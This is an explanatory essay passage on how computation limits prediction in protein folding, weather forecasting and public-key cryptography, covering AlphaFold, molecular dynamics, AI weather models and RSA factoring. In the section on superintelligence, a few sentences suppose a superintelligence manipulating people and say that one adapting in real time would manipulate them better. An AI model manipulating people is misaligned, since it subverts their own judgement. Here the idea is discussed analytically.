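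### Why real proteins fold quickly

These proofs apply to molecules as well as computers. If every HP chain reached its best fold after a modest number of random movements, a computer could simulate those movements and solve an NP-complete problem quickly. So some chains presumably would practically never find their best fold, in a computer or in a test tube. But the proofs concern the worst case, and such chains would be useless to cells.

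Fast-folding chains may not be rare. Karplus describes simulations of a chain of 27 beads on a three-dimensional grid, with random attractions between the beads. The chain can take about 10¹⁶ shapes. Of 200 random sequences, at least 30 reached their best fold within about 50 million steps, enough to visit at most one shape in 200 million. In this model, then, natural selection would have had many fast-folding sequences to act on.

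The simulated chains fold so fast because their energy tends to fall as they get closer to the right shape. In *Protein folding*, Rose credits Robert Zwanzig and colleagues with showing that a suitably biased search resolves Levinthal's paradox. Only a little bias is needed. Without any bias, if each of the 100 links has three equally likely positions and only one is right, the chance that all the links are right at once is one in 3¹⁰⁰, or about one in 5 × 10⁴⁷. At 10⁻¹¹ seconds per shape, the chain would need about 10²⁹ years to find the right one.

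Now suppose the right position is lower in energy than the wrong ones by only twice the typical thermal energy. A link is then about 7.4 times as likely to be in the right position as in either of the wrong ones, so it is right 79 per cent of the time. The chance that all 100 links are right rises to one in 25 billion, and the chain needs about a quarter of a second to find the right arrangement.

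With this bias, the waiting time still grows exponentially, but each extra link multiplies it by 1.27 instead of 3. Researchers have also proposed slower kinds of growth, and *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews the explanations. In one, which Alexei Finkelstein and Azat Badretdinov published in 1997, a half-folded protein is a compact lump with loose chain around it, and the main obstacle to further folding is the extra energy of the lump's surface. The surface of a lump of n amino acids grows like n^(2/3), so the folding time grows roughly like e^(n^(2/3)), though the exponent varies somewhat between proteins. Going from 100 to 200 amino acids then multiplies the time by about 300,000, whereas it multiplies the number of possible shapes by 3¹⁰⁰ if each amino acid has three.

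For such a bias to work, the attractions within the chain must mostly favor the same shape. Physicists call a chain *frustrated* if it can't satisfy them all at once, for example because bringing one pair of amino acids together pulls another pair apart. *Fuzziness and Frustration in the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding* describes natural proteins as minimally frustrated, because evolution has selected sequences whose final shape is strongly favored energetically. A graph of energy against shape for such a protein looks roughly like a funnel, with the final structure at the bottom.

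### Simulating every movement

If a real protein needs only a second to fold, a computer could in principle simulate that second. *Molecular dynamics* attempts this by calculating the force on every atom, moving all the atoms a tiny distance, and repeating. Atoms vibrate so fast that each step can cover only a few femtoseconds, or millionths of a billionth of a second. At 2.5 femtoseconds per step, simulating a millisecond takes 400 billion steps. The steps have to run one after another, so extra processors help only as long as they can share the work within a single step.

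D. E. Shaw Research built the computer Anton for this work. Shaw (2010), in *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins*, notes that the longest earlier published simulation of this kind for a protein covered 10 microseconds and took more than three months on a supercomputer. Anton started work in October 2008 and could simulate over 15 microseconds a day, as Shaw had reported when presenting the machine.

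In the 2010 study, two small proteins, villin and FiP35, started as fully stretched chains. Villin folded after 68 simulated microseconds and FiP35 after 38. Both ended up about 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) from the measured structures. In further runs that let FiP35 fold and unfold repeatedly, it took about 10 microseconds to fold on average, compared with 14 in the laboratory.

*How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) extended this to 12 proteins with 10 to 80 amino acids. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond. Together, the runs covered about 8 milliseconds and included more than 400 foldings or unfoldings. At 15 microseconds a day, the first Anton would take about a year and a half to simulate that much. Eleven of the 12 proteins the team first chose folded into their measured structures. The twelfth was unstable in the simulation, so the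 team replaced it with a relative that has the same overall shape. For eight of the final 12, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms of the measured one.

These runs also showed how the proteins fold. The overall layout of the chain and its local structures, such as helices, appeared before most of the contacts between amino acids far apart along the chain. In nine of the 11 proteins large enough for the comparison, the parts of the structure formed in much the same order from run to run. This fits Levinthal's idea, which he had no means of testing, that local structures guide the rest of the folding.

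The 12 proteins were unusual in folding so fast. *The protein folding 'speed limit'* (Kubelka, Hofrichter and Eaton, 2004) estimates that a chain of n amino acids needs at least about n/100 microseconds to fold, so a chain of 100 could in theory fold in one microsecond. Few proteins come close to that limit. The first Anton would need about 180 years to simulate a single folding of a protein that takes a second to fold. *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021) describes a successor over 100 times faster than any other supercomputer available at the time. The work is proportional to the simulated time, so more computing power allows proportionally longer simulations, but the machine still has to go through every step, as with Rule 30.

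More computing power does not help if the forces are wrong. Calculating them exactly from quantum mechanics would take far too much computation, so simulators use approximate formulas called *force fields*. *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains that the folded and unfolded states of many proteins differ only slightly in free energy (the quantity that decides which state is more common), so even a small error can make a wrong shape the most stable one. An earlier 10-microsecond simulation of FiP35 failed to fold the protein, and Shaw cites later work that attributed the failure to the force field.

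### Predicting the final shape

A biologist who only wants a protein's structure does not need to know how the chain folded. In 1997, Karplus thought methods based on known structures were more likely than direct simulation to predict new ones.

The most useful extra data were the sequences of related proteins. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded structure tend to change together in evolution. Suppose a protein has a positively charged amino acid at position 20 and a negatively charged one at position 95 in most species, but the charges are swapped in some. These two positions probably touch. Opposite charges attract, so a mutation that changed only one of them would have weakened the protein, and natural selection would usually have removed it. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions, and knowing even a few dozen pairs that touch rules out nearly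 all possible shapes.

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, made much better use of such clues than earlier programs. Jumper, who had worked on the Anton study of 2010, led the project. The network keeps one table with a row for each related sequence and another with an entry for each pair of positions. It updates both tables 48 times, using each to improve the other. The entries for pairs have to be consistent with a single three-dimensional shape. If position A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. The network therefore updates the entry for each pair using the entries that link both positions to a third. Its final part treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece and moves the pieces into place. The whole network then runs again on its own output.

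DeepMind trained the network on structures published up to April 2018. An early version then predicted structures for about 356,000 further sequences, and the final version trained on a mixture of these predictions and the measured structures. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores.

AlphaFold 2 was tested in 2020 at CASP14. CASP is a competition, held every two years since 1994, in which teams use protein sequences to predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Across 87 protein domains, or separately folding parts, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the backbone, leaving out the worst-fitting 5 per cent of each domain. The next best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Improving deep learning protein monomer and complex structure prediction using DeepMSA2* reports that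 AlphaFold 2 predicted two-thirds of single-domain sequences with atomic-level accuracy.

Once it has found the related sequences, a later version of the program takes 1.1 minutes on one graphics processor for a protein with 384 amino acids, which is nearly five times the length of the largest protein in the Anton study. For a protein with 2,500 amino acids, it takes 2.1 hours. Between these two sizes, the running time grows roughly as n^2.5, where n is the number of amino acids.

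### Evolution and laboratories did part of the work

AlphaFold 2 is fast because it draws on the results of evolution and laboratory work. Proteins have been mutating and undergoing natural selection for billions of years, and every surviving relative of a sequence is a version that still folded well enough to function. The measured structures are laboratory records of how real proteins folded. Even at six months each, 100,000 structures represent 50,000 years of laboratory work.

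Jumper and colleagues found that the network's accuracy drops substantially when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available for a typical position, and that having more than about 100 adds little. They also repeated the CASP14 predictions without two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater. Leaving out one database lowered accuracy by less than one point on a 100-point scale, and leaving out both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins hardly changed, but a few lost more than 20 points. The team suspects that the network needs related sequences to find the rough shape but can work out the details largely without them.

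Physical simulation contributes almost nothing to AlphaFold 2's predictions. The last step adjusts the atoms using a force field like those in molecular dynamics. This removes impossible bond angles and overlaps between atoms but does not make the prediction more accurate.

The network also solves a slightly different problem from a simulation, because it was trained to predict the structure most likely to appear in the public database of measured structures. Some proteins fold only around a haem group, the iron-containing part that carries oxygen in blood. A correct simulation of such a chain without the haem should fail to fold it. AlphaFold 2 can predict the folded shape without haem in its input, because similar proteins in the database were measured with their haem in place.

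AlphaFold 2 predicts well for sequences similar to those that evolution has preserved. This does not refute the hardness proofs, and nothing suggests that it could find the best fold of an arbitrary HP chain. Levinthal doubted that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would necessarily have a unique fold. AlphaFold 2 also does not show how a protein folds. The team could extract 192 intermediate structures from the network for each protein, but these are stages of a calculation and need not resemble the stages of physical folding.

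### From single proteins to complexes

AlphaFold 2 was much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mainly on contact with chains that have a different sequence. Its successor AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs presented in May 2024, predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. It starts from random atom positions and removes the randomness step by step, as image generators do with pixels. It still uses related sequences, though they play a smaller part in the network. Like AlphaFold 2, it usually outputs a fixed structure, and running it repeatedly from different random starts does not reproduce the range of shapes the molecule takes in solution.

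*New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, May 2026) reported on an open atlas of protein structures predicted with another program, ESMFold2. The original ESMFold, from 2022, used a language model trained on millions of protein sequences instead of looking up related sequences for each prediction. It still needed evolutionary data, but used them during training.

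At the most recent CASP, in Rome in autumn 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and protein complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, uses even more evolutionary data, runs several prediction programs and chooses among the resulting structures. Extra computation thus improves the prediction by supplying more candidates, provided the system can recognise the best one.

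*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, December 2026) tested how well general-purpose AI coding agents could predict protein structures within a fixed time. They did reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, but their accuracy fell sharply without it. They were also barely better than chance at choosing between their own attempts. Counting contacts is enough to compare two folds in the HP model, but choosing between two plausible structures of a real protein takes an accurate energy calculation or a well-trained judge.

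### Proteins that move, mutate or never settle

Many proteins have parts that never settle into one shape, and some have no fixed structure. When DeepMind ran AlphaFold 2 on nearly all human proteins in 2021, it gave confident predictions for 58 per cent of the amino acids. Many of the rest are in these *disordered* regions. The correct answer for a disordered region is an *ensemble*, a list of shapes with the share of time the protein spends in each, so more computing power cannot find a single correct structure. AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts an ordered structure for a disordered region, usually with a low confidence score.

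The effects of single mutations are hard to predict for a different reason. Changing one letter in a sequence of 300 leaves the set of related sequences almost the same, so AlphaFold 2 tends to predict the same shape again, even if the mutation would make the real protein unfold. Predicting the mutation's effect on stability means predicting a small change in free energy.

Microsoft Research developed BioEmu, a generative model that produces whole ensembles, to address both problems. Its training data included laboratory measurements of stability and over 200 milliseconds of molecular dynamics, which would have taken the first Anton more than 36 years to simulate. The trained model generates thousands of independent shapes per hour on one graphics processor, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*. Simulation is slower because it may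 spend billions of steps near one stable shape before moving to another. *Assessing the Performance of BioEmu in Understanding Protein Dynamics* notes that only a few of a protein's shapes are stable enough to observe, so laboratories can't easily supply the rest.

BioEmu's developers report an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, both for the free-energy differences between a protein's stable shapes and for the effect of single mutations on its stability. That is accurate enough to identify severely damaging mutations, but the effects of milder ones remain uncertain. For example, if a protein is folded 99 per cent of the time at room temperature and the model predicts that a mutation will reduce its stability by 2 kilocalories per mole, the mutant should be folded about 77 per cent of the time. If the prediction is off by 1 kilocalorie per mole in either direction, the true figure could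 be about 95 per cent or less than 40 per cent.

The developers also warn that BioEmu may not generalize to proteins unlike those it was trained on, and its reported accuracy does not extend to how strongly drugs bind or how fast a protein changes shape. It can't predict that speed because it draws each shape independently, so its samples have no order or timing. They can show that a protein spends a tenth of its time open and the rest closed, but not whether it opens a thousand times a second or once an hour. To find that out, researchers still have to measure it in the laboratory or simulate the movement step by step.

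## Weather forecasting: where simulation cost and measurement error meet

Two nearly identical states of the atmosphere lead to quite different weather within a few weeks, so a forecaster has to know the starting state very precisely as well as compute what follows from it. Protein folding is less sensitive to the starting state, because a protein usually folds into the same structure whatever shape the chain starts in.

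A numerical forecast divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid of cells and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each one. Given the values in neighbouring cells, the laws of fluid motion and heat determine how fast each value is changing. The program multiplies that rate by a short time step, adds the result to the current value, and repeats. If the wind is cooling a cell by 0.6 degrees an hour, a two-minute step lowers its temperature by 0.02 degrees. Clouds and gusts smaller than a cell don't appear on the grid, so the program uses approximate formulas for their average effect.

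Halving the spacing between grid points in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The time step must halve too, because the calculation breaks down if air or waves cross more than about one cell per step. The forecast therefore takes about sixteen times as much computation, and a thousand times more computation makes the grid only 5.6 times finer. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran the German model ICON with grid spacings from 80 kilometres down to 2.5, shortening the time step from 144 seconds to 4.5. They kept the same vertical levels, so each halving of the grid spacing multiplied the computation by eight, and all five halvings multiplied it by about 33,000.

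### Small errors grow

In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a simulation of a simple artificial atmosphere. He typed in numbers from a printout, which gave 0.506 where the computer had stored 0.506127. The new run followed the old one at first, but after about two simulated months the two bore no resemblance. In 1963 Lorenz published a system of three equations with the same property. In such systems, called *chaotic*, small differences between starting states grow exponentially until the states no longer resemble each other.

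Real forecasts start with much larger errors than Lorenz's rounding. Weather stations, aircraft and satellites don't observe the whole atmosphere, so forecasters estimate its state by combining the observations with a recent short-range forecast. They call this estimate an *analysis*.

Suppose the analysis is wrong by 0.1 degrees, errors double every 36 hours, and a forecast is useless once it is wrong by 6.4 degrees. (*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* reports doubling times of 33 to 37 hours for several AI weather models.) The error reaches 6.4 degrees after six doublings, so the forecast is useful for nine days. Halving the initial error adds 36 hours. Each extra day requires an analysis about 1.6 times as accurate, and each extra week requires one about 25 times as accurate. A thousandfold improvement would extend the forecast from 9 days to 24.

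### The limit of about two weeks

In this example, better measurements always allow a longer forecast, even if the gain is small. But in 1969 Lorenz argued that there might be a fixed limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted, because errors at smaller scales grow faster. An error in a small whirl of air soon disturbs the larger whirl around it, which takes longer to disturb an even larger one. According to a scaling argument in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, each time the starting width halves, the time an error needs to spread to whirls twice as wide is multiplied by about 0.63.

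If an error takes 12 hours to spread from whirls 200 kilometres wide to whirls 400 kilometres wide, it takes 7.6 hours to spread from 100 to 200, 4.8 from 50 to 100, and so on. Infinitely many such steps add up to only about 32 hours, so even an error in the tiniest whirl reaches the 400-kilometre scale in that time. Confining the error to even smaller whirls delays this by almost nothing. The argument does not extend to much larger whirls, because the observed winds follow a different law above roughly 400 kilometres.

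Selz and Craig tested this by starting several ICON runs that differed by only a thousandth of the uncertainty in current analyses. At the finest resolution, the variance of the winds between runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly around rain and storms. They describe how such differences first rearrange the clouds, then spread outwards, and affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

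*Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) lists published estimates of the limit that range from 7 to 15 days, and some later simulations give slightly longer ones. All of these estimates depend on models or scaling arguments, because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with a small change to its starting state.

### Forecasts learned from past weather

Most AI weather models learn from an archive of past analyses called ERA5. During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time, predicts the state some hours later, and adjusts its parameters to reduce the error. To forecast further ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next starting state.

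The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physical model, the IFS. In February 2025, it put an AI model called AIFS into operation alongside the IFS. In July it added a version that produces an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts showing the range of possible weather. ECMWF upgraded both versions in 2026. It says it trained the upgraded ensemble version on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2022 and then on more recent operational analyses.

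AIFS moves forward six hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, while ICON at its finest resolution would need 192,000. ECMWF (2025) estimated that AIFS uses about a thousand times less energy per forecast than the physical model. It is also more accurate on most measures. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report that its errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15 per cent smaller than those of the IFS. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, but it makes the storms too weak.

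AIFS still depends on the physical model for its starting states. When ECMWF changed the physical system in 2026, it had to adapt AIFS to the new analyses, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes some loss of skill, mostly in the Arctic. ECMWF now runs a prototype in real time that avoids this dependence. It learns from observations alone and forecasts directly from the latest 30 hours of them, according to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

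### Record-breaking weather

A model trained on past weather might fail when the weather is more extreme than anything in its archive. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that three AI models underestimated how often temperature and wind records were broken, and by how much, compared with the IFS.

Part of the reason is that those models produced a single forecast, and their training rewarded predictions close to the average outcome. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and the temperature is equally likely to reach 34 or 42. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 38, so the model would not predict a new record even if it had learned the correct probabilities. An ensemble can show both possibilities.

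Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared ensemble forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. A standard statistical correction removed many of the IFS's misses, lowering its figure to 9 to 16 per cent, but WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities of a record than the corrected IFS.

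The results are less clear for the most extreme events. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles, all of which beat the IFS on heat and cold records when scored against ERA5. When scored against ECMWF's operational analyses, three of the four generally did worse than the IFS on heat that just exceeded the old record. Results for wind were mixed. Heat exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the local yearly extremes in only 28 cases. For those cases, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts were about 18 per cent worse than the IFS's. Its overall score was better than the IFS's because it gave less probability to extreme heat that did not occur.

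Forecasters who care only about catching disasters might therefore prefer a different model from forecasters who also want to avoid false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds the same pattern in single forecasts. Physical models usually do better when the test includes only extremes that happened, while AI models do better when false alarms count more heavily than misses.

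### A pocket of reducibility

AIFS produces a forecast in 40 steps, compared with 192,000 for ICON, but it computes less detail. ICON at 2.5 kilometres simulates individual storm systems, while AIFS works on a much coarser grid and predicts no state between its six-hour steps. Computational irreducibility concerns the full detailed outcome, which AIFS does not produce, so its smaller number of steps does not refute irreducibility.

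Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, argue that AI models forecast well because their training data leave out the small, fast motions. They trained networks on a simple system, also devised by Lorenz, in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at every tenth time step, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on all the variables at every step. The network with complete data had learned the rapid growth of small errors, while the other had learned only the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones.

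The same seems to happen with real weather. The AI model Pangu-Weather comes in versions with different time steps. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for only 2. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps, so errors have more chances to build up. They also trained a network to run backwards, and it could reconstruct the weather 6.5 days into the past. Running the physical equations backwards fails almost at once, because friction and mixing, which normally smooth out small differences, then amplify them.

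So the large-scale weather of the next few days appears to be a pocket of reducibility, like the coarse-grained versions of Rule 110. Craig, Selz and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The physics of AI weather models* that AI models may be solving physical equations other than the conventional ones, and find evidence that models with different designs represent the atmosphere in similar ways. The success of AIFS is not evidence that the detailed motion of the air is reducible, although nobody has proved that it is irreducible.

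### Can forecasts reach a month ahead?

The strongest recent challenge to the two-week limit comes from an AI model. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran Google DeepMind's GraphCast from 732 recorded starting states in 2020, then repeatedly adjusted each state to make the forecast better match the weather that followed. On average, this removed 86 per cent of the error at ten days. When they repeated the procedure for 61 of the starting dates with more precise arithmetic and a 32-day window, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

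Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the starting states required knowing the weather that followed. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this, but argue that the most natural explanation for such states is that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are predictable for at least 30 days.

Another possible explanation is that tiny disturbances did change the real weather in the second week, and the adjustment produced a starting state that led GraphCast to the changed weather. Some of the adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. Four days ahead, the adjusted starting states reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21 per cent.

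AI models are also poorly suited to testing the limit. Selz and Craig found that none of the six they tried reproduced the rapid growth of tiny errors in a physically consistent way. In some, small differences grew quickly, but because of numerical noise, and in two of these the fast growth disappeared when they ran the model on a different type of processor. Vonich and Hakim reply that the missing growth may not be a defect if small-scale errors affect the large scales only weakly. Settling this would take a method that finds the better starting states from observations available when the forecast is made.

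### A ceiling on intelligence?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue that some abilities have a provable limit. They imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power but must obey the laws of physics. It cannot measure anything with perfect precision, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty grows until it extends to everything the superintelligence might want to predict, and more intelligence can't supply the missing information.

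The argument is sound for systems that amplify uncertainty from the atomic scale up, but the limit on forecast length depends on how fast small errors grow. If errors doubled every 36 hours at every scale, measurements a billion times more accurate than today's would extend a forecast by 45 days. A limit near two weeks requires small errors to grow much faster than that, and the evidence that they do comes from simulations and scaling arguments rather than a proof.

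Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system can remain predictable when its details do not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular afternoon next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. Some slow weather patterns can also be predicted beyond the two-week limit. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI model that forecasts up to six weeks ahead. Forty-five of the forecasts in its ensemble predicted a sudden warming of the air high above the Arctic 17 days in advance. Such warmings can affect the weather below for weeks. The model's forecast for Christmas week, made four weeks ahead, was only that mild weather was more likely than usual in most of Europe. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the statistics change unpredictably.

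Another reply is that an agent may be able to control a system it cannot forecast. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on someone's palm will be leaning in a minute, because the slightest tilt grows exponentially. But a person who watches the broom and keeps moving her hand can hold it upright. She only needs to predict the broom's motion until her next correction, a fraction of a second later. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed that small, well-timed adjustments can keep a chaotic system on a regular path.

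This kind of control requires frequent measurements and some means of pushing the system back. Nobody has an adequate way to push the weather back, but a speaker in a conversation can see how the other person reacts and respond at once. Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain, if it makes people unpredictable, would make it harder for a superintelligence to manipulate them. This unpredictability would hinder a manipulator who had to plan every word in advance much more than one who could adapt.

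### Missing data and missing computation

The unlimited reasoner would forecast better than ECMWF even with the same observations, because she could use a grid as fine as she liked and consider every state of the atmosphere that fits the observations. AIFS gives some idea of how much the calculation matters. It starts from the same kind of analysis as the IFS, the physical model, and makes errors 5 to 15 per cent smaller, so at least that much of the IFS's error came from the calculation rather than the current observations.

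Better starting states would improve forecasts more. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that reducing the initial error tenfold would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes from around ten days to about 15. The reasoner could achieve part of that reduction by extracting more from existing observations, but the rest would require new ones. If the two-week limit is real, a lack of information prevents anyone from predicting the exact weather a month from now, but more computation could still improve the estimated probability of rain on that day.

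Predicting the exact weather in a simulated atmosphere is limited by computation rather than measurement, even when the equations are chaotic, because the computer stores every starting number in full. If Lorenz had typed in all six decimals, his second run would have repeated the first exactly.

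## Public-key cryptography: hardness built on purpose

The difficulty of computing an answer is a nuisance in chess or weather forecasting, but cryptographers create it deliberately, because an answer that takes too long to compute can keep a bank transfer or a private message secret.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA, the first fully practical *public-key* system, in 1978. Each user has a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the matching private key, so two people who have never met can exchange secrets over a tapped line.

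### A toy RSA key

Suppose Alice chooses the primes 5 and 11. She publishes their product, 55, together with the exponent 3. To send her the number 8, Bob cubes it, which gives 512, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 17. Alice raises 17 to the power of 7, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 8.

Her private exponent, 7, works because 3 × 7 = 21 is one more than a multiple of both 4 and 10, which are one less than her primes, 5 and 11. Fermat's little theorem then implies that raising a number to the 21st power leaves its remainders on division by 5 and by 11 unchanged. Those two remainders determine the remainder on division by 55, so Alice recovers any message from 0 to 54.

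An eavesdropper, Eve, sees 55, 3 and 17. If she factors 55 into 5 × 11, she can find the private exponent, 7, just as Alice did. The public key completely determines the private key, so Eve lacks only computation. Factoring 55 is easy, but real keys commonly use numbers with 617 digits (2,048 bits), which are far harder to factor, though the unlimited reasoner could still do it and read the messages.

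Nobody has ruled out a fast way to undo Bob's cubing without finding the primes. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) describes RSA as only "(probably)" based on the difficulty of factoring.

### When the information really is missing

A *one-time pad* can keep a message secret even from a reasoner with unlimited computing power. Alice and Bob agree in advance on a random key, say 925. To send 471, Bob adds the key digit by digit without carrying and gets 396. Alice subtracts the key in the same way to recover 471.

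For every three-digit message, exactly one key would have produced 396. The reasoner can try all 1,000 keys, but she gets all 1,000 messages and learns nothing about which one Bob sent. In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that this kind of secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. The key must therefore be as long as the message, and Bob can't reuse it. If he encrypts two messages with the same key, Eve can subtract one encrypted message from the other, and the key cancels out.

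With a shorter key, the encrypted text determines the message once Eve has collected enough of it. A newspaper cryptogram replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ keys. Three encrypted letters could stand for hundreds of words, but Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English usually leave only one sensible reading. At around that length, the puzzle changes from information-limited to computation-limited.

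### Functions that are hard to reverse

Public-key systems depend on *one-way functions*. A function is one-way if a computer can calculate it in polynomial time, but every polynomial-time method for finding a matching input from the result fails on all but a negligible share of random inputs. Multiplying two random primes of equal length is the best-known candidate. RSA also needs a *trapdoor*, a secret that lets its owner reverse the function easily, and Alice's is her pair of primes.

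NP-hardness would not be enough to make a cryptosystem secure, because it concerns only the worst case. A cryptographer needs a method that produces a hard problem every time someone makes a key. Factoring a randomly chosen number, for example, is often easy, because half of all whole numbers are divisible by 2.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds, any of which might be ours. In the first, P equals NP and no one-way function exists. In the second, P differs from NP, but hard problems are so rare that nobody can produce them reliably. In the third, people can generate hard problems, but not together with their solutions, so one-way functions still don't exist. In the fourth, one-way functions exist but public-key cryptography is impossible. Public-key cryptography is possible only in the fifth, Cryptomania. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Every call* that P ≠ NP is necessary but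 not sufficient for secure cryptography of this kind.

### Strings that only look random

A *pseudorandom generator* is a fixed rule that stretches a short random string, the *seed*, into a much longer one that no feasible test can tell from coin tosses. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, at most 2²⁵⁶ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length can appear, because each seed produces only one string.

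The unlimited reasoner can run the generator on every seed and check whether the string is among the outputs. A truly random string has at most a one in 2⁹⁹⁹'⁷⁴⁴ chance of being among them. After she reads about 300 bits of a generated string, usually only one seed still fits, so she knows the remaining bits, while everyone else can only guess the next one.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that if nobody can feasibly predict the next bit noticeably better than by chance, the string passes every other feasible test. Suppose some test labels 1,000-bit strings "generated" 60 per cent of the time when they come from the generator and 50 per cent when they come from coin tosses. In a mixed string, the first i bits come from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the rate of "generated" labels rises from 50 to 60 per cent, so at some point a single extra generated bit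 must raise it by at least 0.01 percentage points. At that position, the test's result lets Eve guess the next bit correctly at least 50.01 per cent of the time.

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which counts one bit for each fair coin toss. The million-bit string has at most 256 bits of entropy, because all its randomness comes from the seed. Yao's paper also introduced a *computational entropy*, which depends on how far a feasible program can compress a source's output so that another feasible program can restore it. Under a later definition, a source has at least k bits of computational entropy if no feasible test can distinguish it from some source with k bits of true entropy. By that definition, the generated string has a million bits of computational entropy.

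This allows a short key to replace a long one-time pad. Alice and Bob share a 256-bit seed, stretch it to a million bits and add those to the message. The unlimited reasoner can work out the message, because only one sensible message fits the result, but Eve can learn no more from it than if they had used a real one-time pad.

All of this requires that pseudorandom generators exist, which nobody has proved. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Leonid Levin and Michael Luby showed that these generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

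### What factoring costs

In 1977 *Scientific American* printed a 129-digit product of two primes as a challenge, along with Rivest's estimate that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. Volunteers factored the number in 1994, in eight months, on about 1,600 computers. Computers had become faster, and the volunteers also had a much better algorithm, the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981.

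The best published method for large keys is the *number field sieve*, which began with a 1988 idea of John Pollard's. To factor a number N, it takes roughly e^(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) steps. The exponent grows a little faster than the cube root of the number of digits, so the running time is between polynomial and exponential. The estimates below use this formula, which ignores memory and some slowly changing factors.

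| Number | Digits | Work (RSA-250 = 1) | First public factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-250 | 250 | 1 | February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 260 | 2.6 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 270 | 6.7 | 19 September 2026 |
| a 1,024-bit key | 309 | 200 | none |
| a 2,048-bit key | 617 | 230 billion | none |

Fabrice Boudot and colleagues set the 2020 record using about 2,700 core-years, the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years. The record stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu of the company Cognition factored RSA-260 with graphics processors and AI agents, as kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher who used idle graphics processors.

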